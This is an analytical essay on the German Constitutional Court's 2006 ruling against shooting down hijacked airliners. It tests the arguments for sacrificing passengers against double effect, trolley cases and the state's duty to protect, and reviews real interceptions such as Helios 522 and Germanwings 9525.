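The reply answers the charge that the formula is empty, but it does not show that the judges applied it correctly. Police sometimes act in ways that could kill bystanders, and a bystander hit by a stray bullet has no remedy either. The shootdown differs because the minister knows the passengers will almost certainly die and orders it anyway. The formula gives that wrong a name, but the case against the shootdown rests on the facts that the passengers are innocent, that they cannot escape, and that the state has decided they will die.

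### Occupied, attackers-only and unmanned aircraft

The judges found that neither the right to life nor human dignity prevents the armed forces from shooting down an unmanned aircraft. They thought this obvious and gave it half a sentence. The older English version of the judgment uses "pilotless", but the judges plainly assumed that nobody would be on board. They also held that the state may shoot down an aircraft carrying only attackers.

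Attackers also have dignity, but the judges held that shooting them down does not violate it, because the state is responding to what they freely chose to do. Holding them responsible for events they set in motion "exactly corresponds to the attacker's position as a subject". Treating them as a natural hazard, like a falling rock, would respect them less. Attackers differ from the passengers in that they control the danger and can end it at any moment by turning away or landing.

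Control of the aircraft also changes who bears the risk of a mistake. People alone in an aircraft who have no hostile plans can show this by changing course when a fighter appears beside them or fires a warning shot. If they carry on, the judges reasoned, the remaining doubt about their motives is attributable to them. Passengers on a hijacked airliner cannot clear up a misunderstanding this way.

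Because killing the attackers still limits their right to life, the judges went on to test whether it was proportionate:

- The aim of saving lives is weighty enough to justify so serious a step.
- A shootdown can achieve that aim in at least some cases.
- No milder measure works equally well, because airport searches and background checks cannot prevent every hijacking.
- The burden on the attackers is lighter than it looks, because they caused the emergency and can end it, while the people in the target area usually cannot get out of the way.

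The argument from responsibility fits a committed terrorist better than it fits the mentally ill man over Frankfurt in 2003, whose glider would have counted as carrying only attackers. The judges knew that the Act covered such people, yet they justified killing attackers by their "self-determined" conduct. That is a poor reason for killing someone whose illness has destroyed his self-determination. The judgment also contains a better reason, that the danger comes from him and the state is defending others against it. But this is the ordinary logic of self-defence, and it no longer sounds like respect for him as a responsible agent.

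The state must also protect people under the flight path from falling wreckage, and the judges left this to the minister to assess in each case. The parties had told the court that nobody would fire if debris was certain to injure people in a densely populated area. Under that policy, the air force could not have shot at the glider while it circled the bank towers. For the clause to be valid, it was enough that a shootdown would kill only attackers in some conceivable cases.

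### Why the whole clause fell

On fundamental rights alone, the judges could have struck down the clause only for aircraft carrying innocent people and kept it for aircraft that were unmanned or carried only attackers. But the clause relied on constitutional provisions that let the armed forces help the Länder in disasters, and the judges held that these provisions did not allow the use of military weapons or let a single minister decide in place of the cabinet. The federal parliament therefore lacked the power to enact any part of the clause, so all of it was void.

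The ruling left the government with no lawful means of shooting down even an aircraft carrying only terrorists until the constitution was changed, as Ladiges pointed out in correcting Lepsius. Lepsius had written that in this case "the state may shoot down the aircraft". Human dignity would permit it, but the police lacked the weapons and the air force was not allowed to use its own. *Abermals Nachhilfe aus Karlsruhe*, a report by the civil liberties group Humanistische Union, says that Dieter Wiefelspütz called the ruling the heaviest political defeat of his life. He had helped to steer the Act through parliament and had argued that no amendment was needed.

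Ladiges added that the ruling gives attackers a reason to take passengers along, since the state then has no lawful way to stop the aircraft. This incentive exists but is probably small, because attackers who want a large aircraft full of fuel will usually find passengers on it anyway. The incentive would matter more to someone choosing between a cargo aircraft and an airliner.

### War, the survival of the state and criminal guilt

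The judges ruled only on peacetime operations. They did not define "defence", the one purpose for which the Basic Law gives the armed forces a general power to act. Lepsius believed that they had limited the term to attacks by another state's armed forces. Ladiges replied that the question had not arisen, because the clause was based on the rules for disasters. The judgment supports him on this point too. A government might therefore argue that a large terrorist attack from abroad is a matter of defence and that the ruling does not apply to it.

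Ladiges saw that this leads to a dilemma. If the state may kill innocent people in wartime, their dignity has less protection in war than in peace, which is hard to reconcile with a constitution under which dignity is inviolable. If it may not, the armed forces could hardly defend the country, since almost any serious fighting kills civilians. The judges avoided the dilemma by restricting their ruling to peacetime, but gave no reason why the protection of dignity should depend on whether the country is at war.

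The judges also left open whether citizens might have a duty to sacrifice their lives for the community when an attack threatens to destroy the state and its legal order. Some constitutional lawyers had proposed such a duty, and the judges cited Enders as an example. They did not need to decide the question because the Act dealt with disasters and crimes, and even a politically motivated crash of the kind it covered would not threaten the state's existence. They did not say how grave an attack would have to be to do so.

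The judges expressly declined to say how criminal law should treat a minister who orders the shootdown of an occupied aircraft despite the ruling, or a pilot who carries out the order. The Armed Forces Association had asked for a rule that would reliably protect soldiers from prosecution and civil claims, including in foreign courts. The ruling of 15 February 2006 left German pilots without that protection and voided the clause that would have made the shot lawful in Germany.

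## The arguments for sacrificing the passengers, tested one by one

Defenders of the shootdown clause gave five reasons why the state might lawfully kill the passengers of a renegade aircraft: they had consented by boarding, they would die anyway, they had become part of the weapon, they owed a sacrifice to the community, or the state had to protect the people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected all five, most of them in a paragraph or two. Critics have since developed versions of some of these arguments that are harder to dismiss.

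In *Una cuestión de principios* (2006), the Spanish public lawyer Rodríguez de Santiago explains why the judges could be so brief. The defenders wanted them to weigh lives, either by lowering the value of the passengers' right to life or by setting some higher interest against it, and the judges refused. He describes this using the German legal theorist Robert Alexy's distinction between principles, which the state must achieve as far as possible but which can give way to weightier principles, and rules, which the state either keeps or breaks. The judges found in the guarantee of dignity a rule that the state may not treat people as mere objects, and held that the clause broke it.

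If the state may never treat people as mere objects, defenders of a shootdown cannot justify it by showing that it does more good than harm. They have to show that the rule does not cover the case, because the state can shoot down an occupied aircraft without treating the people in it that way. Beltrán de Felipe and Rodríguez de Santiago (2007), in *Shooting Down Hijacked Airplanes?*, call the judges' approach the "absolutization" of human dignity. A later version of their article, *Shooting Down Hijacked Aeroplanes?*, ends by critically examining how far law can regulate emergencies at all. Rodríguez de Santiago's 2006 commentary mostly defends the judges' method, but in its last line he raises a question he thought they had left unanswered. He believed the state could not simply stand by during such an attack, and asked how it was supposed to act.

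### Consent by boarding

People who board an airliner accept security searches, the captain's authority and a small risk of dying in a crash. Some defenders of the clause thought that passengers also accepted being shot down, because the statute was public and they flew anyway, and that having agreed to it, they could not complain if it happened. The judges called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".

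Passengers do not consent to being shot down by boarding a plane, because accepting a risk does not give anyone permission to bring it about. A pedestrian who crosses a busy road knows that drivers sometimes kill people, but she has not agreed to let one run her over. David Hume made a similar point in 1748 against philosophers who thought that people consented to a government by staying in its territory. He wrote that one might as well say a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule because he does not jump into the sea. To give informed consent, passengers flying from India to London would have had to study the law of every country on the route. The six people who challenged the German clause flew often, and they clearly refused consent by going to court.

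A better argument replaces the agreement that nobody made with one that everybody would have made. Suppose people had to choose a rule about renegade aircraft before knowing whether they would be in the air or on the ground. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both used this kind of choice to test the rules of a society, though they disagreed about what people would choose. Take someone who only wants to stay alive, and let

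- *a* be the chance that she is one day on board an aircraft that the air force would shoot down under the rule,
- *s* be the chance that people on that aircraft would survive if the air force held its fire, and
- *g* be the chance that she is one day on the ground and dies unless the air force fires.

Without the rule, her risk of dying is *a*(1 − *s*) + *g*. With the rule it is *a*, ignoring people the wreckage might hit. So she is safer with the rule whenever *g* is greater than *a* × *s*.

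If nobody on board could survive anyway, *s* is zero, so everyone who might be in a target area gains from the rule and nobody's risk goes up. This result is strong because it doesn't require trading one person's life for another's. But if *s* is more than zero, people's interests differ. An airline pilot who lives in a village has a large *a* and a tiny *g*, while a clerk in a Frankfurt bank tower who never flies has no *a* at all. The clerk should vote for the rule, and the pilot may well vote against it. Both the pilots' association and the cabin crew union opposed the German clause. We can hide these differences by supposing that people choose the rule without knowing their own jobs or homes, but the real pilot may then ask why she should be bound by a bargain that suits an imaginary person and not her.

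The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a more general objection to Rawls, that a hypothetical contract is not a contract and so binds nobody. It may still show that a rule is fair, but the same reasoning supports rules that most people find appalling. In 1975 the British philosopher John Harris described a lottery in which doctors kill a randomly chosen healthy person whenever the organs would save two or more patients. The lottery raises everyone's chance of a long life, so someone who only wants to stay alive should agree to it.

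A supporter of the shootdown rule must distinguish it from the lottery, and can point to two differences. The passengers of a renegade aircraft may have only minutes left, whereas the organ donor had a long life ahead. The surgeons also need the donor's body, whereas nobody needs the passengers' bodies. If both claims are true, the argument from advance agreement survives the comparison, but the judges rejected both.

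### "Doomed anyway"

According to Beestermöller's *Ist im Krieg gegen Terrorismus alles erlaubt?* (2005), the new law was based on the idea that the people in the aircraft could not be saved and that more people would die with them if it was not shot down. The aviation lawyer Elmar Giemulla, as reported by Rodríguez de Santiago, distinguished this from an ordinary conflict of life against life, in which someone must choose between one group and another. Here, he argued, the choice is between the deaths of the people in the aircraft alone and the deaths of both those people and the people on the ground. Another German lawyer, Manfred Baldus, applied this argument to New York, where he said thousands of people would have lived if the two aircraft that hit the towers had been shot down in time.

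This version of the argument avoids a dispute about numbers. In 1977 the American philosopher John Taurek denied that we should save five people rather than one simply because five is more. He imagined someone who owns a drug that one patient needs all of to survive, while five others need only a fifth each. Taurek thought the owner could fairly toss a coin, since each person would lose only their own life and nobody would suffer five deaths. Critics such as Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon reply that if one life balances one life, adding another person to either side must make some difference. Otherwise, we are treating that person as if she were not there.

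But Taurek's coin toss makes sense only if each side has something to lose. If the passengers will die whatever the minister does, a shootdown shortens their lives by only a few minutes and saves the people below. Someone who refuses to add lives together, and so rejects the argument from numbers, can still prefer a shootdown on the "doomed anyway" premise.

One of the judges' two answers was that life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left to live. Müller, in *Identifying German Legal Approaches to Terror*, criticizes the ruling on other points but agrees with it here. He argues that if remaining lifetime counted, officials could compare the ages of the passengers with those of the people below, and hospitals could send dying patients home to free beds for patients with better prospects. He adds that someone's last minutes may be especially precious, because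 people use them to pray or to telephone their families.

Müller's examples show that dying people keep their rights, but they do not quite show that how long they have left to live is irrelevant once somebody has a separate reason for acting. In *Sobre la licitud de la destrucción de una aeronave agresora* (2013), the Chilean legal scholars Joaquín García-Huidobro and Alejandro Miranda Montecinos take a position between the court and the defenders of the clause. They hold that the fact that the passengers will die anyway can never by itself justify killing them. In their view, it matters only after one has established that the deaths are neither the aim of the shot nor the means to it. It then helps to decide whether the good done outweighs the harm.

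They borrow an example from Juan Azor, a Spanish Jesuit who wrote around 1600. A pregnant woman may run from a fire even if running could kill her child. She does not want the child to die, and its death would not help her escape. Her reason for running is stronger because both of them would be in mortal danger if she stayed, but that danger would not permit her to kill the child for some advantage. This seems the most sensible role for the premise, though it means the premise gives little support to either side until the dispute about means and side effects is settled.

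The judges also gave a factual answer. A minister usually cannot establish reliably that the passengers are beyond rescue, and the passengers themselves may do something that makes the shot unnecessary. The people on United 93 were fighting their hijackers when it crashed, and nobody on the ground could have known whether they were about to win. This is a good answer to the 2005 clause, but it would not apply if a minister did know that nobody on board could survive. Only the judges' claim about equal protection would then remain.

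### Part of the weapon

Some defenders described the passengers as part of the weapon. They argued that the hijackers have turned the whole aircraft into a missile, including everything and everyone in it, and that a state that may destroy a missile may destroy all of it. On this view, the people on board have to accept being treated this way. The judges called this treatment of people as parts of a thing "a blatant denial of the human quality of the victims".

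García-Huidobro and Miranda Montecinos believe that the state may sometimes shoot down an occupied aircraft, but they too reject the argument that the passengers are part of the weapon. In their view, the parts of a weapon are the things that make it work as one. The passengers are aboard against their will, and the weapon would work just as well without them and be no less destructive.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished innocent threats from innocent shields in 1974, and the distinction makes the mistake clearer. If someone throws a man down a well and his body is about to crush you at the bottom, he is an innocent threat, because he will kill you though he has done nothing wrong. If an enemy ties an innocent woman to the front of a tank, she is an innocent shield, because she threatens nobody but you cannot hit the tank without hitting her. Philosophers disagree about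 whether you may kill the falling man in self-defence. Even if you may, it does not follow that you may kill the woman on the tank, and the passengers are much more like her.

The comparison isn't perfect, since the hijackers of 11 September did not take passengers along to keep fighter jets away. An attacker in Germany might now do so because, according to Ladiges, passengers legally protect the aircraft from being shot down, even if they may not in practice.

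The argument that the passengers have become part of the weapon is the weakest of the five defences. It fails because they add nothing to the weapon, but this also creates a difficulty for the court. If the plane would be just as dangerous without the passengers, their deaths do not contribute to the rescue, yet the judges wrote that the state kills them "as a means to save others".

### Used as a means, or killed as a side effect

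García-Huidobro and Miranda Montecinos propose testing whether someone uses a victim as a means by asking whether he would have done the same thing if the victim had not been there. The minister would still order the shot if there were no passengers aboard, so by this test their deaths are a side effect, however certain they are.

The test comes from the doctrine of double effect, which holds that nobody may kill an innocent person as a goal or as a means, but that people may sometimes do something that kills innocent people as a side effect. Catholic theologians in sixteenth-century Spain worked out how it applied to war. The closest of their cases to a hijacked aircraft comes from Luis de Molina, who in 1593 considered Turkish galleys rowed by captive Christians. He thought a defender could fire on the galleys even knowing that the rowers would die.

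Francisco de Vitoria had already set two further conditions in 1539. There had to be no less harmful way to win, and the good had to be in proportion to the harm. An army should not kill many innocent people inside a fortress to fight a few enemies if taking the fortress would contribute little to victory. The modern law of armed conflict keeps much of this in its rule against excessive civilian deaths.

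Müller reaches the same conclusion using the trolley problem. A runaway tram is heading for five people. In one version, a bystander can switch it to another track, where it will kill one person. In another, he can stop it only by throwing a heavy man in front of it. In surveys, most people say they would divert the tram but would not throw the man. The second rescue requires the heavy man's body, while the first would still work if the side track were empty. Müller compares the passengers to the person on the side track and concludes that a shootdown does not always violate their dignity.

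One might object that this distinction separates things that are too close together. Philippa Foot, the British philosopher who introduced the tram case in 1967, also described a party of cavers trapped by a fat man stuck in the only exit. Water is rising behind them, and they have a stick of dynamite. It would be absurd for them to say that they wanted only to blow him to pieces and that his death was a side effect. It may sound just as absurd for a fighter pilot to say that he is aiming at the fuselage and not at the 200 people sitting in it.

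The cases differ, however, because the fat man's body is itself the obstacle, whereas the obstacle in the air is a large machine full of fuel. Without the fat man, nobody would light the fuse. The pilot's statement is true, even though it sounds unpleasant.

Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher sympathetic to judging acts by their consequences, had a more troubling reply, which García-Huidobro and Miranda Montecinos discuss. A pilot who bombs a factory, knowing that the bombs will also kill people living nearby, does not treat those people as means, but he treats them as nothing, since they play no role in his plan. If respect for people requires treating them as ends, it is not enough to avoid using them.

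The Chilean paper answers that Vitoria's conditions express respect for the civilians, because they require an attacker to look for a gentler method and to give up the attack if it would do too much harm. It also cites survivors of German concentration camps, who said that death at the hands of their guards would have been absurd to them but that death from an Allied bomb would not. The testimony is moving, but it does not prove much about hijacked airliners, because the prisoners badly wanted the Allies to win and an airline passenger has no comparable stake in the minister's decision.

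The ruling looks vulnerable on this point. In a 1987 decision that Müller cites, Germany's highest court had already held that the right to life does not protect civilians from the incidental effects of weapons used against an enemy in a lawful defensive war. The ruling's Kantian wording has also not always helped its reputation outside Germany. In *Kant and shooting down hijacked airliners*, Bertram (2011) discusses a BBC programme on justice featuring the American philosopher Michael Sandel. Bertram thought the programme's discussion of this case best summed up why both the utilitarians and the German Kantians came across as "slightly unhinged".

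But answering the objection about means does not show that the minister may fire, because Vitoria's conditions still apply. García-Huidobro and Miranda Montecinos admit that double effect cannot justify the 2005 clause by itself, because a defender must face a real attack, not just an apparent one. Molina's gunner could see that the galley was hostile, but an airliner has no guns and does nothing hostile until it hits its target.

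The judges' other objection, that the state decides unilaterally whether the passengers live, is also still standing.

### A sacrifice for the community

States ask some citizens to die for others when they conscript soldiers and order them into battles that many will not survive. Few people think that this by itself turns the soldiers into objects. Some German lawyers concluded that passengers might have a similar duty. The criminal lawyer Michael Pawlik argued in 2004 that the ordinary law of emergencies could not justify the shootdown clause and that any justification would have to come from the logic of war. Otto Depenheuer, a professor of public law, went further in *Selbstbehauptung des Rechtsstaates* ("The Self-Assertion of the Constitutional State", 2007). He wrote of a "citizen's sacrifice" and thought that a state that could never demand one would be unable to defend itself.

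The judges left open whether such a duty exists, but only for attacks that threaten to destroy the state. Even the attacks of 11 September would not meet that condition, since they never brought the American state close to collapse. Lepsius welcomed the ruling partly because he thought the judges had implicitly rejected special justifications for emergencies. That reading goes a little too far, since the judges left one such justification open.

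Even where that threshold is met, the comparison with soldiers is poor. An officer orders soldiers to risk their lives, but he does not order their own artillery to kill them. He usually gives them weapons and training, and he hopes they come back. The German constitution also lets people refuse armed service on grounds of conscience. García-Huidobro and Miranda Montecinos quote Thomas Aquinas on the virtue of a soldier who exposes himself to danger for the common good, but that virtue depends on the soldier doing it himself. A person must be able to carry out a duty or fail to carry it out. A passenger can do neither, because the minister makes the sacrifice on her behalf and she may never hear about it.

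The passengers also may not be German citizens. An airliner over Germany may carry Indian engineers, Brazilian tourists and babies. If the duty comes from membership of the German community, most people on a flight from Delhi to London do not have it. If everyone has the duty because they are human, it is not a citizen's duty, and the comparison with conscription doesn't support it.

A defender could reply that the law often lets the state take people's property, and sometimes their liberty, without their consent and in the name of solidarity. That is true, but people who lose property or liberty are still alive to be compensated. The argument therefore depends on whether a community may take a life as it takes a tax, and the examples of voluntary or half-voluntary sacrifice that make the idea attractive do not help to answer that question.

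### The people on the ground

Unlike the defenders' earlier arguments, which try to weaken the passengers' claim, their best one is that the people in the tower are just as innocent and have the same right to life. The state forbids them to use force in most situations and promises to protect them in return. Josef Isensee, one of the German lawyers whom Müller cites on this exchange, wrote in 1983 of a fundamental right to security. If the state can keep its promise by firing a single missile, it seems to owe that to the people in the tower.

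The judges accepted that the state has a duty to protect life. It normally has a wide choice of means, though in special cases only one effective means may be left. Even then, the means must be constitutional, and killing the passengers is not. On the state's freedom to choose, the judges relied on a case from 1977. The Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, had kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the president of the German employers' association, and demanded the release of imprisoned members. His family asked the court to order the government to comply. The court refused, and the kidnappers killed him. The state had a duty to protect Schleyer, but that duty did not give him a right to one particular measure.

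Lepsius was struck by how little space the 2006 judgment gave this duty, since it was hard to imagine a better case for it and the interior minister, Otto Schily, had relied on it. He predicted the doctrine's "jurisprudential death" and welcomed it, because he thought lawyers used the doctrine to turn their own readings of the constitution into demands on parliament.

Tatjana Hörnle, a German criminal lawyer, takes the people on the ground much more seriously. In *Hijacked Airplanes* (2007) she argues that a private person who shot down the aircraft would commit a wrong, though the law should excuse it, but officials have duties to both groups. The passengers have a defensive right not to be killed by the state, and the people below have a protective right to have the state guard them against killers. Hörnle thinks that no argument about rights can settle a conflict between the two, and that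 it is then legitimate to save the greater number.

The argument depends on whether the two rights are equal. Müller gives two reasons for ranking the defensive right higher. The Basic Law states the defensive right expressly, while the court derived the protective right from the Basic Law in a 1975 abortion case. A state that kills someone also interferes more directly with that person's life than a state that fails to stop a murderer. Müller cites Wolfram Höfling, Steffen Augsberg and Reinhard Merkel for the strictest conclusion, that a state must stay passive if it can protect one person only by violating another's defensive right. He does not go that far, because he thinks the ranking holds only in the abstract and that how severely each side would suffer in the actual case also matters. He would permit a shootdown if the crash is absolutely certain and imminent, and forbid it if the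 authorities are acting on assumptions.

Foot's tram example supports the ranking. She thought that our duty not to harm people is generally stricter than our duty to help them. Her tram driver may steer towards one person instead of five because he will kill somebody either way, and killing one is the smaller breach of the same duty. García-Huidobro and Miranda Montecinos compare the minister to this driver, but the comparison fails because if the minister does nothing, only the hijackers kill anyone.

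The minister is more like the bystander at the switch, whom the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In 1985 Thomson thought the bystander was allowed to turn the tram. In 2008 she changed her mind and argued that someone who would not give up his own life to save the five may not make a stranger do so. So it is not settled whether the bystander may throw the switch, and calling a death a side effect is not enough to show that causing it is permissible.

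Still, the passengers are already in danger, whereas the person on the side track is safe until the bystander acts. This makes the minister's decision easier to justify than the bystander's, provided the passengers really have little chance of surviving. The minister, unlike a passer-by, has also promised to protect the five. Both points support Hörnle's argument.

In the Chilean paper's thought experiment, the minister holds back because the passengers have a small chance of retaking the cockpit. They fail, and the aircraft kills thousands. If holding back was reasonable at the time, the state surely did not treat those thousands as objects. If failing to protect someone always violated their dignity, the state would violate somebody's dignity whether or not it shot the aircraft down, and a ban that forbids both options cannot guide anyone.

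The court avoids this result by treating a failure to rescue differently from a killing. Many people would agree, and it is a respectable reason for the ruling. But ranking the duty not to kill above the duty to rescue does not follow from the passengers' dignity alone, because the people in the tower have dignity too. Hörnle rejects this ranking for officials. The court and Hörnle ultimately disagree about whether a state that has taken on the job of protecting people may still appeal to the difference between killing and letting die.

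### Four test cases

The positions diverge when the numbers and facts change. The table applies four of them to three invented cases. The answers are inferences from each position, since no author discussed these exact figures.

| Case | Federal Constitutional Court | Double effect (García-Huidobro and Miranda Montecinos) | Saving the greater number (Hörnle) | Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 passengers, 3,000 people below | No | Yes, if the attack is real and nothing milder would work | Yes | Only if the crash is certain and imminent |
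| 300 passengers, 30 people below | No | Doubtful, unless the 300 will die anyway | Only if the 300 have almost no chance | Only if the crash is certain and imminent |
| Certain death for everyone on board within a minute | No | Yes, if the good is in proportion | Yes | Yes |

**Three passengers and 3,000 people below.** The hardest case for the court is a small charter jet with three passengers, heading for a concert hall with 3,000 people inside. Whether the passengers are doomed makes no difference here, because even a good chance of saving them would weigh little against 3,000 deaths. A supporter of the ruling must say that the minister should let the jet continue. The usual defence is that if saving 3,000 lives justifies shooting down the jet, somebody will argue that saving 300 does, and then 30.

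Many philosophers who believe in strict prohibitions still think they can be overridden when enough is at stake. The judges may have left room for such a threshold when they declined to rule on attacks that threaten the state's existence. If so, the threshold is odd, because it depends on the survival of a legal order, and an attack that killed 3,000 people would not meet it.

**300 passengers and 30 people below.** For anyone counting lives, the answer now depends on the passengers' chances of survival. If all 300 will die anyway, firing means 300 deaths instead of 330. If they have better than a one-in-ten chance of surviving, firing can be expected to lead to more deaths than holding fire. Vitoria's warning about killing many innocent people to fight a few enemies applies here too.

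People who would fire at the charter jet may well hesitate over this airliner, even if someone assures them that everyone on board is doomed. Strictly speaking they should not, because in both cases the shot would save everyone on the ground and shorten the passengers' lives by only minutes. Perhaps they do not believe the assurance, or perhaps they feel, as the judges did, that killing 300 people is terrible even if someone else would kill them a few minutes later.

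If the passengers are certain to die within a minute, the judges can no longer reply that nobody knows what will happen. They must say that a person with 60 seconds left has a claim against the state that outweighs the remaining lives of everyone below. The passengers' right not to be killed is as strong as ever, but they lose less by being killed when they have so little time left, and it is difficult to see why that should count for nothing. This is the strongest case for firing, and Müller's exception seems right in principle.

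This case will hardly ever arise, though. An airliner one minute from its target is probably already over the city. A fighter pilot would have to receive an order, fire and hit the aircraft within that minute, and the wreckage would fall on the suburbs. If the authorities fire earlier, they have more time to do it safely but less reason to be certain that the airliner will be used as a weapon.

**Passengers who radio their consent.** The judges rejected the idea that buying a ticket implies consent to being shot down. They did not consider passengers who call the ground and ask the air force to shoot. Such a request would answer the judges' best objection, that the state decides unilaterally whether the passengers live. The passengers would also be offering the sacrifice themselves, as Depenheuer's argument requires. The shot might still be unlawful, because German criminal law punishes killing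 even at the victim's serious request.

In practice the request would have to come from everyone. Children cannot give it, whoever is on the telephone may be speaking under a hijacker's threat, and some passengers may agree only if their own attempt to retake the cockpit fails first. If 299 people consent and one refuses, a minister who orders the aircraft shot down still kills her against her will to save others. Consent is most plausible on a cargo aircraft, where two or three crew members locked out of the cockpit might all speak to the ground. It would help least on a full airliner, the case the German legislators had in mind.

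## What can be known about the aircraft in the minutes available

The pilots and cabin crew who gave evidence to the Federal Constitutional Court in 2005 thought that a defence minister would almost never know in time that hijackers were flying an aircraft and meant to crash it into people. The judges believed them, and most of the interceptions described below support their view. Arguments about firing on an occupied aircraft usually treat both facts as known.

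### What the crews told the court

According to the Cockpit Association, which represents German airline pilots, an interceptor can get only so close to a suspect airliner without endangering it, and even making visual contact is often difficult. The association considered the resulting information "vague at best", even in perfect weather. A fighter pilot may see that someone is sitting in the cockpit, but the association thought a hijacker's motives would remain speculative until the very end.

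The pilots also argued that a minister who waits for established facts will in all probability give the order too late, while one who doesn't wait will be acting on suspicion. They concluded that the 2005 procedure could work only if the state overreacted from the outset. This objection is strong even if sacrificing the passengers is acceptable in principle. The government replied that the clause demanded the greatest possible certainty, but that requirement doesn't help the minister establish the facts in time. The Bundestag's own lawyers called it almost inconceivable that anyone would ever use the clause in a country as densely populated as Germany.

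The cabin crew union UFO described how news from the cabin would reach the minister. A flight attendant, who may be under armed threat, tells the cockpit what she can see. The pilots, if they still control the radio, tell a controller, who tells the minister's advisers. Each of them can misunderstand or leave something out, and the situation on board can change within seconds, so the minister might hear that attackers hold the cabin just after the passengers have overpowered them.

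The judges found no sign that either association was being unrealistic. They held that a statute could not authorise the deliberate killing of innocent people in a hopeless situation, "especially when such uncertainties exist". The word "especially" makes the uncertainty an aggravating factor and not the basis of the ruling.

### Who bears the risk of a mistake

If only attackers are on board, the judges held that they must bear the risk of any remaining doubt, because attackers, unlike passengers, can turn the aircraft away when a fighter warns them. The judges also expected the authorities to establish the facts sooner and more reliably in such a case, because they would not be relying on a frightened flight attendant to relay messages through a locked door.

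This reasoning suits cases like the one in Hungary in August 2026 that InternetUA's *Пасажирський літак налякав військових* (2026) recounts. A man stole a light aircraft and flew towards the nuclear power station at Paks until Gripen fighters intercepted him. Whatever he intended, he was at the controls and could change course.

The judges allowed doubt about who was aboard to count against the attackers if there were "no indications" of uninvolved people in the aircraft. This rule works badly when the people aboard cannot respond. In September 2022 a Cessna business jet flying from Spain to Cologne stopped answering its radio, flew past its destination and crashed into the Baltic off Latvia. Fighter crews sent to look saw nobody in the cockpit, though four people were on board. Passengers lying unconscious in a small cabin give no indication that they are there, and an unconscious pilot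 cannot respond to a warning shot. The rule is fair to people who could respond and choose not to, so someone must first establish that they can.

### An unconscious crew over Athens

On 14 August 2005, while the German case was pending, Helios Airways Flight 522 left Larnaca in Cyprus for Athens and Prague. The pilots had not noticed that the switch controlling cabin pressure was set to manual. The cabin lost pressure as the Boeing 737 climbed, and lack of oxygen incapacitated the pilots while the autopilot kept flying the plane. The table gives the main events in Greek local time, from the official investigation report, AAIASB's *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006).

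| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:20 | The captain's last radio exchange with the airline ends |
| 10:12 | Athens controllers call the aircraft and get no answer |
| 10:29 | It flies over Athens airport at 34,000 feet, then turns back towards the island of Kea and circles |
| 11:24 | Two F-16 fighters reach it |
| 11:32 | An F-16 pilot reports an empty captain's seat, a figure slumped over the other controls and three motionless passengers in oxygen masks |
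| 11:49 | A man without a mask enters the cockpit and takes the captain's seat; the left engine runs out of fuel |
| 11:54 | The cockpit recorder picks up two distress calls, the second in a very weak voice |
| 12:03 | The aircraft crashes into hills north-west of the airport, killing all 121 people on board |

The Greek authorities treated the silent airliner as a possible renegade, though accounts differ on when. To Vima's *Helios Airways Flight 522* puts the alert to the national operations centre at 10:25, while the Los Angeles Times' *121 Die in Mystery Crash of Airliner* puts the "renegade alert" at 10:55. The aircraft passed over Athens airport between those two times, almost an hour before the fighters reached it, so an attacker could have struck the city before they arrived.

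After reaching the airliner, the F-16 pilot needed about eight minutes to report what was in the cockpit. He flew around the airliner, looked in from both sides, signalled and called on the radio. An airliner at 800 km/h covers more than 100 km in eight minutes. The Greeks had time for such a careful inspection only because the autopilot was flying the plane in circles.

The inspection led to the right conclusion, but at 11:49 the situation became much harder to interpret. A man entered the cockpit of the suspected renegade, sat in the captain's seat and ignored the fighter beside him. Within about a minute the aircraft turned steeply and began to descend near Athens. Anyone who had not seen the slumped figure and the oxygen masks could have taken this for a hijacker beginning his attack. The man was probably a cabin attendant who held a commercial pilot's licence, and he was trying to save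 the aircraft. The turn began when the engine stopped. He did not acknowledge the fighters until the airliner was down to about 7,000 feet, when he moved his hand.

### A false hijack code

Most interceptions are shorter and end better. On 4 July 2026 a Cathay Pacific Airbus flying from Hong Kong to London lost contact with Romanian controllers. The alert came at 13:42 local time and two Hungarian Gripens took off at 13:51, according to AeroXplorer's *Intercepted By NATO*. Flymag's *Hungarian Gripens intercept Cathay Pacific A350 after ATC contact loss over Romania* reports that they met the airliner near the Hungarian border and gave a visual signal, after which its crew came back on the radio. The airliner had stayed on its authorised route. Thirteen days later Italian Eurofighters took off to intercept a flight from Crete to Luxembourg, and the crew and controllers again restored contact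 during the mission, according to the Italian Air Force's *Defence* (2026).

An airliner that stays on course but doesn't answer its radio is only mildly suspicious. German controllers faced a much more alarming case on 13 October 2026, when a Corendon Airlines Boeing 737 flying from Corfu to Nuremberg transmitted 7500, the transponder code for a hijacking, and nobody could reach its pilot by radio. Two Eurofighters from Neuburg escorted it until it landed safely, and Nuremberg airport briefly stopped flights. The airline blamed a malfunction in the radio communication system, according to Reuters' *Germany scrambles jets after airline radio glitch sends false hijack alert* (2026). If that is right, both warnings came from the same fault, so the second added almost no evidence of a hijacking.

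Even when a crew answers the radio, fighter pilots cannot be sure that the plane has not been hijacked. Four days after the Corendon flight, a British Airways crew flying from Cyprus to London was silent for about half an hour while approaching and entering Germany. The crew then reached the fighters on the emergency frequency and asked them to stay behind so as not to frighten the passengers, according to InternetUA, which was repeating a story from the British website LADbible. One Eurofighter flew alongside anyway to look into the cockpit. If the story is accurate, the German crew was right to check, because a hijacker on 11 September 2001 had also told everyone that things were fine.

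### Pilots who attack their own aircraft

Looking into the cockpit helps least when the attacker is one of the pilots. On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit at 10:30. Within a minute the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, had locked him out and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps at 10:41, killing all 150 people on board. French civil controllers and the air defence service called the aircraft but got no answer, and no fighter reached it in time.

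A fighter crew alongside would have seen a pilot in the correct seat and an airliner descending steadily. Crews also descend without permission when the cabin loses pressure, sometimes before they have time to talk to anyone. Even a minister who had known that Lubitz meant to crash would not have known where. Lubitz was heading for a mountainside, so shooting the aircraft down would have saved nobody.

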